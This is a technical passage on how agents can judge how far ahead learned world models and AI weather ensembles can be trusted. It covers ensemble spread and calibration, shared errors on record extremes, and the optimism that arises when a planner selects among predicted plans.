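A model fitted with hindsight can match events that no one could have predicted. For example, one simple chaotic rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. In binary, each step moves the number's digits one place to the left. If a number of one half or more counts as heads, anyone can record thirty coin tosses, write them as binary digits with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and use the result as the starting value. That value looks like any other, and the rule will reproduce all thirty tosses from it even though coin tosses are unpredictable,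 but it gives no information about the thirty-first toss.

Weather is much more orderly than coin tosses, and GraphCast has less freedom than this example suggests. The starting data contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather GraphCast has to reproduce from them. This makes the fit more impressive but not conclusive, because each weather map closely resembles the one before it and so adds little new information.

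Two other results suggest that much of the improvement depends on hindsight. On average, the corrections strengthened the tropical circulation, which other studies suggest is too weak in ERA5. But adding this average correction to every starting state reduced the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the gain came from corrections specific to each case. In the forecasts fitted to 14 days, errors began growing as fast as in an ordinary forecast once the fitted period ended.

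**Some of the correction helps GraphCast without making the starting state more accurate.** Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the corrected starting states to Pangu-Weather. If the changes had only fixed errors in ERA5, they should have helped both models about equally. Pangu-Weather's largest gain was a 21% drop in squared error at four days, when GraphCast's error fell by 62%. Some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. The comparison is a little unfair because Pangu-Weather takes in only one of the two starting maps that GraphCast uses and has no input for vertical wind. The 21% gain is still the best evidence that some of the corrections were real improvements. Running a physics-based model from the same states would be a stronger test.

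Vonich and Hakim report that the weighted mean squared error of the fitted forecasts doubled every 5.8 days between day 2.5 and day 14, which means the typical error doubled about every 11.6 days. They warn against treating the 5.8-day figure as the atmosphere's own rate. When they started GraphCast from slightly different states without any fitting, the differences doubled about once a day from day three. At that rate, an error would grow almost 3,000-fold in 11.5 days. The typical error in the fitted forecasts only doubled over the same 11.5 days, because the fitting had selected starting states whose errors stayed small.

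### What a model's own sensitivity can establish

If two starting states both agree with the observations, but a model's forecasts from them differ by more than twice the tolerance, at least one forecast must be outside the tolerance. Rapid divergence can therefore show that an agent shouldn't rely on a single forecast, provided the divergence isn't numerical noise. But forecasts that diverge slowly aren't necessarily reliable, because both may be wrong in the same way. By Selz and Craig's test, there is no finite limit to how far ahead the 24-hour Pangu-Weather network can forecast, yet its real forecasts fell below the usual standard after 9.3 days.

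Training can also change a model's sensitivity. *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) describes a penalty that makes errors grow more slowly when a model runs on its own predictions. The penalty may improve forecasts, but it doesn't make the real system less chaotic. An agent that calculated its forecast horizon from the model's exponent would become more confident even if its forecasts had not improved.

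Where an accurate simulator exists, its error growth can be compared with the learned model's by measuring both in the same way. *Learning to Emulate Chaos* (2026) estimates the largest Lyapunov exponent once with the original equations and once with the learned model, using the same starting difference, number of steps and rescaling rules. One exponent isn't enough for a system whose small-scale features change quickly, so the comparison should cover several sizes of starting error, including the size the agent will face.

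Without a simulator, the agent has to compare its old forecasts with what happened. This gives the forecast horizon for its sensors' current errors, which is usually what a decision needs. It doesn't show how much the horizon would grow with better sensors, and a coarse-grained model can't show this by comparing its own runs from slightly different starting states. Such a model also can't be trusted to show how much a very small action would change the future, because taking the action or not is also a small difference in starting state.

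## Reading uncertainty from the spread of an ensemble

An error-growth rate describes how quickly forecasts fail on average, but an agent has to decide how far to trust today's forecast. Forecasters estimate this from an ensemble's *spread*, the standard deviation of its members. If the members stay close together, today's forecast should be accurate, provided the ensemble covers the main sources of forecast error.

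### Building an ensemble

**Vary the starting state.** The forecaster takes the best estimate of present conditions and adds errors as large as the instruments could plausibly have made. Bonte and Vannitsem (2026), in *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts*, give the formula for IFS ENS, ECMWF's physics-based ensemble:

xᵢ = x_a + (edaᵢ − average eda) + svᵢ

x_a is the best estimate of the present, and edaᵢ is one of a set of alternative estimates that ECMWF also produces. The last term combines *singular vectors*, patterns of error chosen because they grow most over a set period. ECMWF tunes their size so that the spread matches the forecast errors. This method covers uncertainty about the present, which is epistemic because better observations would reduce it.

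Developers can build an ensemble by training several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks' predictions differ where the data don't settle the answer, so their spread also captures epistemic uncertainty. Google's WeatherNext 2 used four separately trained networks. Its successor, described in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), uses two networks and *dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network. All ensemble members have the same parts switched off during training, but each has its own random set switched off when forecasting. This widens the spread of forecasts. The extra spread is needed because a network learns to match its spread to its errors on the training data, and its errors on new weather are larger.

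Ensembles can also be made with less compute by altering the weights of existing models without further training (*Stochastically Perturbed Weights*, 2026). At ten days, the best of these ensembles scored only 0.036 below AIFS ENS, ECMWF's purpose-built AI ensemble, on a skill scale where 0 is climatology and 1 is a perfect forecast.

**Sampling a probabilistic model** is one way to make an ensemble. The weather model GenCast turns random noise into a weather map in many small steps, while another, AIFS ENS, adds noise inside its network. Each new draw of noise produces another ensemble member. This captures aleatoric uncertainty only in the sense of what the model can't predict from its inputs. That can include the effects of errors in the starting maps, which better data would reduce.

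An agent can combine all three methods. For each ensemble member, it draws a starting state, picks one network, and runs a rollout with fresh noise at every step. It should usually keep the same network for the whole rollout. Suppose the networks have constant errors that typically differ by one unit per step, and the system adds these errors up without amplifying them. After 25 steps, the spread is about 25 units. If the agent picked a network at random at every step, the errors would partly cancel and the spread would be only 5 units.

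### Why the average beats a single forecast

Predicting with the average of many ensemble members instead of a single member cuts the average squared error almost in half, if the members and the real outcome are independent draws from the same distribution. A single member is like a guess at the direction of the passing storm's push in the earlier example, which had twice the average squared error of predicting the average push.

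The usual single forecast starts from the best estimate of the present, so at first it is more accurate than a random ensemble member. For the first few days it is close to the ensemble average, because small errors in opposite directions cancel when the members are averaged. Later, the single forecast still contains a detailed sequence of storms, many in the wrong place, while the average smooths out whatever the members disagree about.

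Choi and Hong (2026), in *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution*, compared several AI forecasts with the average of IFS ENS on weather from 2020. The averages of GenCast and of their own ensemble, Astra, had errors about 6% smaller than the IFS ENS average at day five and 2% smaller at day ten. By day ten, the single forecasts from GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi were worse than that average. The gap would probably be larger for a more detailed single forecast, since these three models already produce smooth maps.

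The average of an ensemble can be a poor forecast. If half the members predict that a storm will hit Lake Mendocino and half predict that it will miss, the average is moderate rain, which no member predicts. The operator should estimate the flood risk from the share of members in which the lake overflows.

### How large the errors should be

An ensemble is *reliable*, or well calibrated, if the real outcome behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members. Let that distribution have mean μ and variance σ². The outcome differs from μ with variance σ². The average of M members also differs from μ, with variance σ²/M. These two differences are independent, so their variances add:

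average squared error of the ensemble mean = σ² + σ²/M = (1 + 1/M) σ²

The ensemble's own variance, averaged over many forecasts, estimates σ². It has to be the version that divides by M − 1.

For an ensemble of 10 members with an average variance of 4, the squared error of the mean should average 1.1 × 4 = 4.4. If the observed average is 9, the spread-to-error ratio is √(4.4/9), or about 0.70. The errors are 43% larger than the spread implies, so the ensemble is overconfident. A ratio above one would mean that the ensemble is too wide.

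A low ratio can come from bias or observation error as well as from members that are too close together. If the forecasts in the example are 2 units too high on average, this bias contributes 4 of the squared error of 9. Subtracting it leaves a squared error of 5 and a ratio of 0.94, so the agent should correct the bias before widening the ensemble. If errors in the observations used for checking have variance r, the expected squared error rises to (1 + 1/M) σ² + r.

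### Rank histograms and the ranked probability score

A *rank histogram* checks the whole distribution. For each past forecast, one sorts the M members from lowest to highest and records where the outcome falls among them, which gives a rank from 1 to M + 1. In a reliable ensemble, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat. With ten members, the outcome should fall outside their range in two cases out of eleven. If it does so more often, the histogram is U-shaped and the ensemble is too narrow. A hump in the middle means the ensemble is too wide, and a slope means it is biased.

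A forecast can be reliable but so vague that it is useless, so forecasters also want *sharpness*, meaning a narrow range of outcomes. The *continuous ranked probability score*, or CRPS, measures both. *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models* (2026) gives the formula for members x₁ to x_M and outcome y:

CRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term is the members' average distance from the outcome. The second lowers the score according to how far the members are from one another. A lower score is better, and for a single forecast the score is the absolute error. Suppose the outcome is 10. Two members at 9 and 11 score 0.5. Two members at 13 score 3, while members at 8 and 18 score 2.5, although their average is also 13. The wider pair scores slightly better because its spread allows for the chance that 13 is wrong.

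This formula favours large ensembles. A reliable ensemble of M members has a score 1 + 1/M times that of an infinitely large one, the same factor as before. To compare ensembles of different sizes, forecasters use a "fair" version that divides the second sum by 2M(M − 1).

### Telling an easy day from a hard one

An ensemble can pass the spread–error test without showing whether today's forecast is more or less reliable than usual. Suppose half of all days are easy to forecast, with an average squared error of 1, and half are hard, with an average of 7. An ensemble with a variance of 4 every day passes the test, because the average squared error over all days is also 4. But if an error of more than 4 units is dangerous, the ensemble's spread implies a risk of about 5% every day, when the real risk is almost zero on easy days and 13% on hard ones.

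The problem barely affects the average CRPS. If the errors follow a bell curve, a large ensemble with the right variance each day scores 1.03, and one with a variance of 4 every day scores 1.09. That 6% difference is about the size of the gap between some leading weather ensembles.

A better test sorts past forecasts by their spread, divides them into groups, and compares each group's typical error with its spread. The errors should grow with the spread. This test takes many forecasts because chance affects each one. In the example, a randomly chosen hard day has a smaller error than a randomly chosen easy day 23% of the time, even though the hard days are much more uncertain.

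In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) made a climatology forecast of wind speed from the 50 most recent observations at each weather station. Its 96% intervals contained almost exactly 96% of outcomes, although it used no information about the coming weather.

### How well weather ensembles do

AI ensembles are now more accurate than IFS ENS on most measures of large-scale weather, but not on all measures of local weather. The comparisons below come from Choi and Hong, Kocsis and Baran, Rasp and colleagues, and Lang and Magnusson's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (2025).

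| Ensembles compared | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GenCast and IFS ENS | Weather maps from 2020, days 1–10 | GenCast's CRPS 7.1% lower |
| AIFS ENS v1 and IFS ENS | Upper-air weather, March 2024 to March 2025, days 1–15 | AIFS ENS up to 25% better |
| AIFS ENS v1 and IFS ENS | Wind at 9,246 stations, September to November 2025, days 1–15 | AIFS ENS's CRPS about 4% higher |
| WeatherNext 3 and WeatherNext 2 | Upper-air weather in 2024, medium range | WeatherNext 3's CRPS about 5% lower |
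| WeatherNext 3 and AIFS ENS v2 | Upper-air weather, July to August 2026, first week | WeatherNext 3's CRPS about 10% lower |

Google also says WeatherNext 2 performs about 10–20% better than GenCast. These improvements extend the lead time modestly. Rasp and colleagues estimate that WeatherNext 3's 5% improvement lets it forecast about six hours further ahead at the same level of skill.

Better scores don't guarantee the right spread. Choi and Hong report that Astra's ratio of spread to error, averaged over eight variables, rose from 0.90 on day 1 to 1.00 on day 15. From day 9, it was closer to 1 than GenCast's or IFS ENS's. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) found that GenCast's spread was often too wide at longer lead times. *U-Cast* (2026) reports a CRPS 5.0% better than IFS ENS's on average, though its ensemble was slightly too narrow at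 short and medium lead times.

The spread of AIFS ENS v1 was also too wide for many upper-air variables. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* shows this for the temperature at a height of about 1.5 km between days two and eight. Lang and Magnusson suspect that the cause is the starting perturbations, which come from IFS ENS and were tuned for a model with larger errors. Training may also have contributed, because all members then started from the same state and the network had to produce the whole spread from noise. In daily use, the members start from different states, which adds more spread.

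At the weather stations, however, Kocsis and Baran found that the spread of both AIFS ENS and IFS ENS was much too narrow, with strongly U-shaped rank histograms. Both had a worse CRPS than the simple climatology forecast. The two findings are compatible because a station measures wind at one point, while a model predicts it for a grid box about 9 or 30 km wide. Local variation inside the box adds to the error but not to the spread, so an agent that acts at one place can't rely on a spread checked only on large-scale maps.

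Ensembles can be poorly calibrated for rare events in particular. Rasp and colleagues found that WeatherNext 3's ensembles tended to have too little spread in the strength and size of tropical cyclones, more so than WeatherNext 2's, perhaps because the larger model had overfitted the cyclone data. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) compared GenCast with FourCastNet 3 and found very similar global scores. GenCast scored better around tropical cyclones but underestimated peak winds at short and intermediate lead times.

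**The spread can have the right size but the wrong pattern.** Bonte and Vannitsem examined 100 forecasts of the pressure pattern about 5.5 km up, from July to November 2025. They calculated how much of each forecast's error the best combination of the 50 members' deviations from their average could reproduce. At long lead times, the reproducible part was about 0.7 times the length of the full error, for both IFS ENS and AIFS ENS. Since 0.7 squared is about a half, about half the squared error lay in patterns that the ensemble didn't contain. Random patterns with the same mix of large and small features reached about 0.45 at those lead times. At the start of the forecast, the real ensembles reached 0.38 and the random ones 0.35, so the members' patterns gave almost no information about where the error was. Bonte and Vannitsem think that 50 members are too few at short lead times, and they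 suggest combining the two ensembles because they covered partly different patterns. These results concern large-scale weather, and AI ensembles may still lack the fast growth of very small errors.

### Disagreement between neural networks

In reinforcement learning, the usual ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same records of states, actions and outcomes. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, treat each network as one plausible version of the environment. For a state s and an action a, their measure of uncertainty is

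U(s, a) = standard deviation of μ₁(s, a), …, μ_N(s, a)

where μₙ is the average outcome that network n predicts.

One example is a choice between two slot machines. The training records contain only plays of the first machine, which pays out half the time, so they give no information about how often the second pays. After training, the networks' predictions differed about ten times as much for the second machine as for the first. The first machine's next payout is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the networks give similar estimates of its average payout. The spread of their predictions therefore measures epistemic uncertainty and leaves out the randomness of the outcome.

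Many agents subtract a multiple of U from the predicted reward to discourage actions that the data don't cover. With a large enough penalty, the agent always plays the first machine, even if the second is better. Ni and colleagues instead train an agent to do well on average across all the networks and to learn from the results of its actions. Their agent briefly tries the second machine, then stays with whichever seems better. It does slightly worse than the penalized agent if the second machine is bad, and much better if it is good. Trying the second machine makes sense when a bad choice loses one payout, but not when it could flood a town. Other agents use disagreement between the networks to decide where to cut a rollout short.

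Compared with a weather ensemble, this measure omits several things.

U does not measure uncertainty about the present state, because all the networks receive the same state. If every network has learned the logistic map perfectly, they never disagree and U is zero everywhere, but an error of one ten-millionth in the starting state still ruins the forecast after about twenty steps.

U doesn't capture future randomness because it compares only the networks' average predictions, so a lake with violent but well-documented storms looks safe. If each network also predicts a variance, the agent can add the average of those variances to U² to get the total variance for one step.

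U measures the uncertainty of a single prediction. To find the uncertainty twenty steps ahead, the agent has to run each network forward twenty steps and measure how far the rollouts separate.

Weather centres keep checking their ensembles' spread against what happened. Separately trained networks need the same check, because nothing in their training makes their disagreement equal to their error. A U of 0.5 might go with a typical error of 0.5 or of 5. The networks can also share a mistake, so their disagreement can be small when their error is large.

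### Turning spread into a reliable horizon

An agent can correct a badly scaled spread by using past forecasts. Kocsis and Baran did this for wind speed by replacing each ensemble with a bell curve cut off at zero. Its centre and squared width were

centre = a + b² × ensemble mean

squared width = c² + d² × ensemble variance

For each station and lead time, they chose the a, b, c and d that gave the best CRPS over the previous 60 days. If d is zero, the ensemble's variance doesn't indicate which days are hard to forecast. The corrected forecasts from both ensembles were significantly better than climatology up to day 11. The uncorrected forecasts were worse than climatology, so the correction gave them a useful horizon without improving the weather models.

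*Conformal calibration* doesn't assume a bell curve or any other shape, but it needs *held-out data*, past cases that nobody used to train or tune the model.

1. For each of n held-out forecasts at a given lead time, divide the absolute error of the ensemble mean by the spread. Call the result the score.
2. Choose an acceptable failure rate α, such as 10%.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
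4. Multiply today's spread by q to get a limit on today's error.
5. Repeat for each lead time. The reliable horizon is the last lead time before the limit exceeds the tolerance.

With 99 past forecasts and a 10% failure rate, q is the 90th smallest score. As with a rank histogram, if today's forecast is like the past ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among them, so it is no larger than q at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the ensemble is poor, but a poor ensemble gives wide limits and a short horizon.

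The next table uses invented figures and a tolerance of 6 units.

| Lead time | q | Calm day: spread and error limit | Stormy day: spread and error limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.4 | 0.8 and 1.9 | 1.2 and 2.9 |
| 3 days | 2.1 | 1.6 and 3.4 | 2.6 and 5.5 |
| 5 days | 1.9 | 2.6 and 4.9 | 4.0 and 7.6 |
| 7 days | 1.8 | 3.6 and 6.5 | 5.5 and 9.9 |

The horizon is five days on the calm day and three on the stormy one. A large, reliable ensemble with bell-shaped errors would have a q of about 1.64, so this ensemble is overconfident, especially on day one.

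The 10% failure rate applies to each lead time separately, so the chance of exceeding the limit at least once by day five is higher. If the agent needs the whole forecast to stay within its limits, it should score each past case by its largest ratio at any lead time tested, and use one q at every lead time.

The method needs at least 99 past cases for a 1% failure rate and at least 999 for a 0.1% rate, which is almost three years of daily forecasts. With fewer cases, it can't give a finite limit.

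The guarantee also assumes that the past cases and today's are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their probabilities. Real forecasts often break this assumption. When ECMWF changed how it estimates the starting state, AIFS v1's temperature errors near the ground rose by up to 20%, according to Clare, Hahner and colleagues in *Implementation of AIFS v2*. Limits calibrated before the change would have been too narrow afterwards. ECMWF avoided the problem by introducing a retrained AIFS ENS on the same day as the new starting states, 12 May 2026. Using only recent data helps with gradual changes such as the seasons, but it leaves fewer cases. When Kocsis and Baran tried 30 days instead of 60, their corrections became unstable at lead times beyond ten days.

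An agent can break the assumption by the way it chooses plans. If it compares a hundred plans and picks the one with the best predicted outcome, that plan's forecast tends to be too optimistic. The held-out cases should therefore be forecasts for plans that the agent selected in the same way. If the agent changes how it selects plans, it needs new cases.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all days. If four days in five are calm, the limits could hold on 98% of calm days and only 58% of stormy ones and still average 90%. Dividing by the spread reduces this difference only to the extent that the spread distinguishes hard days from easy ones. An agent that acts mainly during storms should calibrate on storms alone, even though this leaves it with far fewer cases.

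## Finding where an ensemble agrees and is wrong

Calibration can widen an ensemble's error limits to cover its usual mistakes, but a small spread can still hide a large error in situations unlike the calibration cases. This happens when all the members make the same mistake. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part, identical in every member, and an individual part. If C is the average square of the shared part, V is the variance of the individual parts and M is the number of members, then

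spread² = V

average squared error of the ensemble mean = C + V/M

With C = 4 and V = 1, increasing the ensemble from five members to a hundred leaves the spread at 1 and reduces the typical error only from 2.05 to 2.00, because extra members average out only the individual part of the error. The spread matches the error, as in a reliable ensemble, only if C happens to equal V.

Ensemble members can share an error because they learned from the same faulty records, have the same architecture, or lack the same variable. If five networks predict a lake's level from past levels and rainfall, but none receives the release schedule of the reservoir upstream, they may agree closely about tomorrow's level and all miss the effect of water already released upstream. Different architectures don't necessarily solve this. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that the butterfly effect is missing from AI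 weather models with very different architectures, and they attribute this to what the training data leave out.

### Rollouts that drift back to familiar states

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested whether disagreement between networks tracks the true error in Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from camera images. A Dreamer agent learns its policy from rollouts inside a world model, which predicts how a latent state and the reward will change.

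The experiment used four simulated tasks: swinging a pole upright on a moving cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move forward. For each task and each of two versions of the world model, Berger and colleagues trained the agent five times with different random seeds. They also trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state, and used their disagreement as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. After training, they ran 50-step rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per training run.

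The researchers picked the ten states in these rollouts where the ensemble disagreed least, as examples of familiar situations, and the ten where it disagreed most, as examples of unfamiliar ones. They started ten new rollouts from each. To find the true error, they carried out the same actions in the simulator from the same starting position. They added a decoder to translate the latent states into body positions and compared these with the simulator's.

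In rollouts from familiar states, the error kept growing while disagreement stayed low. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen from familiar states, even though the predicted body positions were still moving away from the true ones. When the model received a new image before each prediction, it stayed accurate if it started from familiar states and recovered if it started from unfamiliar ones. The failure therefore appears when the model runs for many steps on its own predictions.

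Berger and colleagues think the rollouts drift towards parts of the latent space that were common in training. For example, if most of the training data show the cheetah running smoothly, a model that starts a rollout with the cheetah on its back may soon predict a running cheetah. All five networks agree about how a running cheetah moves, but the real one is still on its back. Different states converge in the learned model, as they do in a contracting system, although they stay apart in the real system.

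The drift also seems to affect the predicted reward. Berger and colleagues compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the same actions earned in the simulator, using all 1,000 starting states. The predictions were accurate when the model received new images at each step, but too high on average in rollouts without them. This is likely because a trained agent spends much of its time doing the task well, so familiar states tend to have high rewards. An agent that treats low disagreement as a sign of accuracy would then be most confident in some of its most over-optimistic forecasts.

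For comparison, Berger and colleagues looked at an ensemble that works on directly measured quantities, such as joint angles and speeds, instead of images. Its rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, and disagreement rose along with the error. Earlier studies had also found disagreement informative in models of this kind. The comparison is only qualitative and covers one task, a simulated cheetah. The researchers also chose that rollout because its disagreement was high, so it couldn't have revealed a case of low disagreement and large error.

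The main result has two weaknesses. First, states picked for unusually high disagreement will tend to show less of it later by chance. That can't explain the rollouts from familiar states, where disagreement was low from the start and the error still grew. Second, the five networks each predicted one step ahead along a single shared rollout, while the error built up over all fifty steps. Running each network forward separately, as weather centres do with ensemble members, might have produced more spread. It would not have helped if all five had drifted to the same familiar states, and the experiment didn't test this.

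### Weather records

Record-breaking days are a natural place to look for shared errors, because no member's training data includes such a value for that place and time of year. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examines 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records from 2020. Each record is a value more extreme than any at the same location in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) had larger errors on these records than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, at nearly all lead times. The further a value went past the old record, the more the AI models underestimated it.

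The AI models also tended to forecast records at the same places and times, which Zhang, Fischer and colleagues take as a sign of shared errors, perhaps from common training data. The correlation alone doesn't establish this, since two accurate models would also agree.

Judging forecasts only on days that turned out to be extreme can mislead, because these three AI models each give a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and a model correctly forecasts the mean. On days that pass 40°C, the temperature averages 41.1°C, so the forecast is 3.1°C too low. On days that pass 42°C, it is 4.7°C too low. Even a perfect forecast of the average therefore shows the same growing underestimate. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection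 to the claim that AI models can't extrapolate.

Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted false alarms as well as misses. These are their results for heat records in 2022, combining forecasts from one to ten days ahead:

| Model | Share of records missed | Share of record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% |
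| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% |

HRES missed fewer records partly because it forecast 52% more of them than occurred. It did better on scores that ignored false alarms, while the AI models did better on scores that heavily penalized them. For an agent trying to avoid a rare disaster, the AI models' high miss rates matter most, and agreement among several such models that no record will occur would be weak reassurance.

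These were all single forecasts. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared whole ensembles on the heat records of 2022. The physics-based ensemble, IFS ENS, was the one whose members most often agreed and were wrong. At midday on 19 July, London was hotter than at midday on any July day in the 1979–2017 data. Four and a half days ahead, IFS ENS and the AI ensembles gave similar forecasts. As the day approached, the members of IFS ENS converged on a temperature that was too low, and 36 hours ahead all 50 were below the actual temperature.

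Across the world's land, 39–45% of heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than every member of the IFS ENS ensemble predicted, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for the operational version of GenCast. Even a reliable ensemble would miss more than one in 51 records, the usual rate for all outcomes, because record days are unusually hot. A fairer measure includes all days, not just record days. In forecasts made three days ahead, records occurred 48% more often than the IFS ENS probabilities implied, but 3% less often than the WeatherNext 2 probabilities implied.

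Much of the shared error in IFS ENS was a consistent bias. When Wessel and colleagues corrected its forecasts using errors from 2018 and 2019, only 9–16% of records were above every member's forecast. But the correction went too far, and records then occurred only 72% as often as forecast. The AI ensembles did much worse at weather stations than on the map. About half of station records were above every AI member's forecast, compared with 62–63% for IFS ENS.

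Van Velthoven and colleagues examined where such improvements come from. Two days ahead, their four AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than IFS ENS on the part of the forecast above the old heat record. For WeatherNext 2, about 99% of the gain came from cases in which no record occurred. When a heat record did occur, its forecast as a whole was about 3% worse than that of IFS ENS. It raised fewer false alarms but gave no better warning of actual heat records. For the most extreme cold records, by contrast, all four AI ensembles did better than IFS ENS when the records occurred. There were only 28 of the most extreme heat records, too few to support firm conclusions.

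The reference data can be wrong too. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in the starting states of HRES, but only 317,268 were in both. Models scored better when tested against the dataset they were trained on. An AI ensemble can therefore share an error with the reference data, and the test will miss it.

GenCast and WeatherNext 2 produce their ensembles in different ways but make similar errors on tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* reports that WeatherNext 2 forecast storm position better than IFS ENS for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but that both AI ensembles had too little spread and underestimated peak winds by similar amounts at short and intermediate lead times. The training data may explain the weak winds, since both models first learned from ERA5, which also underestimates peak winds in cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone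 forecasting with AI* supports this explanation, reporting that a model that also learned from a dedicated cyclone database predicted storm strength better than specialized regional models.

A local record is a milder test of a forecasting model than an event with no counterpart anywhere in its training data, because the data may include similar events from other places. In April 2024, rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around Dubai reached 60 mm in twelve hours, while the maximum in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that GraphCast and AIFS forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead, but FuXi forecast less than 33 mm. They think the successful models learned from similar, equally heavy storms elsewhere, and they found no evidence that the models could extrapolate from weaker ones.

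### Why planning makes overestimates worse

In all these weather tests, the forecast did not affect which situation arose. A planning agent uses its forecasts to choose actions that affect what happens next, and it tends to choose those whose value the model overestimates.

Suppose that N actions are equally good and the model scores each with an independent error drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the highest score, which belongs to the action with the largest error. If Φ(x) is the chance that one error is below x, the chance that all N are below x is Φ(x)^N. For 100 actions, this reaches one half at about 2.46, which is the median of the largest error. On average, the model overrates the chosen action by about 1.5 standard deviations when there are 10 actions, 2.5 when there are 100, and 3.2 when there are 1,000. Considering more actions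 therefore makes the forecast for the chosen one worse, even though the model is unbiased for each action.

The same thing happens to estimates of safety. Suppose 100 release schedules would each bring a lake to a peak of 98 units, 2 units below overflowing, and a model predicts each peak with a standard error of 1 unit. The schedule with the lowest predicted peak will appear to leave about 4.5 units to spare when it really leaves 2.

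Planning still helps if some actions are better than others. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the action that looks best out of 100 is on average 1.8 units better than a typical action, but the model predicts an advantage of 3.5. The example also assumes independent errors. Similar plans usually have similar errors, so a thousand small variations on one plan may behave like a much smaller number of independent plans, and an error that is identical for every plan doesn't affect the choice.

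Averaging five networks reduces overrating only if their errors differ. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average's error falls to 0.45, and the best-looking of 100 equally good actions is overrated by 1.1 instead of 2.5. If all five networks make the same error on each action, it is still overrated by 2.5. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement steers the agent away from actions that the networks score differently, but not from those that they all overrate by the same amount. Selection may also have added to the optimism in *Biased Dreams*, since Dreamer's policy had learned from rewards predicted by the model. Berger and colleagues didn't separate this effect from the drift towards familiar states.

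### Tests for false agreement

The most direct test comes from *Biased Dreams*. Before the agent acts, the evaluator saves the predicted states, the predicted reward and the ensemble's disagreement at every step. The agent then carries out the same actions without replanning. The evaluator looks for large errors among the cases with low disagreement, because an average over all cases can hide them.

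In a simulator, this takes little more than computing time, and the tester can return to the same starting state. On a real robot or dam, each rollout takes time and may do damage, so nobody can carry out dangerous plans to check the forecast. The test also misses problems that don't come up in the rollouts. If 300 independent rollouts produce no serious surprise, the true rate of such surprises could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence level.

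Holding out a whole region or type of event tests the model on situations absent from its training data. A random split is a much weaker test, because neighbouring moments from one storm can end up in both the training and test sets. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI model FourCastNet without any cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 and found that it couldn't forecast Category 5 storms, the strongest. When they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model could still forecast Category 5 storms there, apparently because it had learned from the other basins. All the versions had similar accuracy on global weather, so an ordinary score would not have revealed the difference.

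Anyone repeating this test with an ensemble should also check whether the members disagree more about the events removed from the training data. If the error rises but the disagreement doesn't, the spread can't be used as a warning of that kind of event. The main drawback is that every member has to be retrained. Sun and colleagues did not retrain GraphCast or AIFS from scratch for the Dubai study because it would have been too expensive. The test also covers only the kinds of event that someone thought to remove, and it examines a retrained copy rather than the model in use.

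Comparing models of different designs requires no retraining if the other models already exist. For the Dubai storm, a user of GraphCast could have seen from FuXi's much lower forecast that the amount of rain was uncertain, though not which model was right. Running the extra models can still take a lot of computing. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* used more than 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips to forecast 125 cyclones with GenCast and FourCastNet 3. GenCast took about half an hour for each 15-day ensemble member, and FourCastNet 3 took about a minute.

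This comparison misses errors that come from shared data, such as the weak cyclone winds. A physics-based model is a better check on an AI model than another network trained on ERA5, because its equations don't come from that dataset. But it has its own biases, as the London forecast showed.

None of these tests measures the effect of selection unless it uses the actions that the planner chose. To measure that effect, the tester records the predicted value of each chosen plan, carries the plan out, and averages the difference between prediction and result. The tester then does the same with plans picked at random from those the planner considered, to separate the model's general bias from the extra optimism due to selection. This comparison requires real trials of plans that the agent would otherwise have rejected, and the tester has to repeat it whenever the model, the planner or the number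 of plans considered changes. It also misses harm that appears after the trial ends.

A less demanding check is to score the chosen plan with a network that took no part in the search. Suppose each network's error has a part common to all the networks and a part of its own, both with a standard deviation of 1. If one network picks the best-looking of 100 equally good plans, its score for that plan will be about 3.5 too high on average. A second network's individual error did not affect the choice, so its score will be only about 1.8 too high. The gap between the two scores reveals about half of the overestimate, and the rest appears only when the agent carries out the plan.

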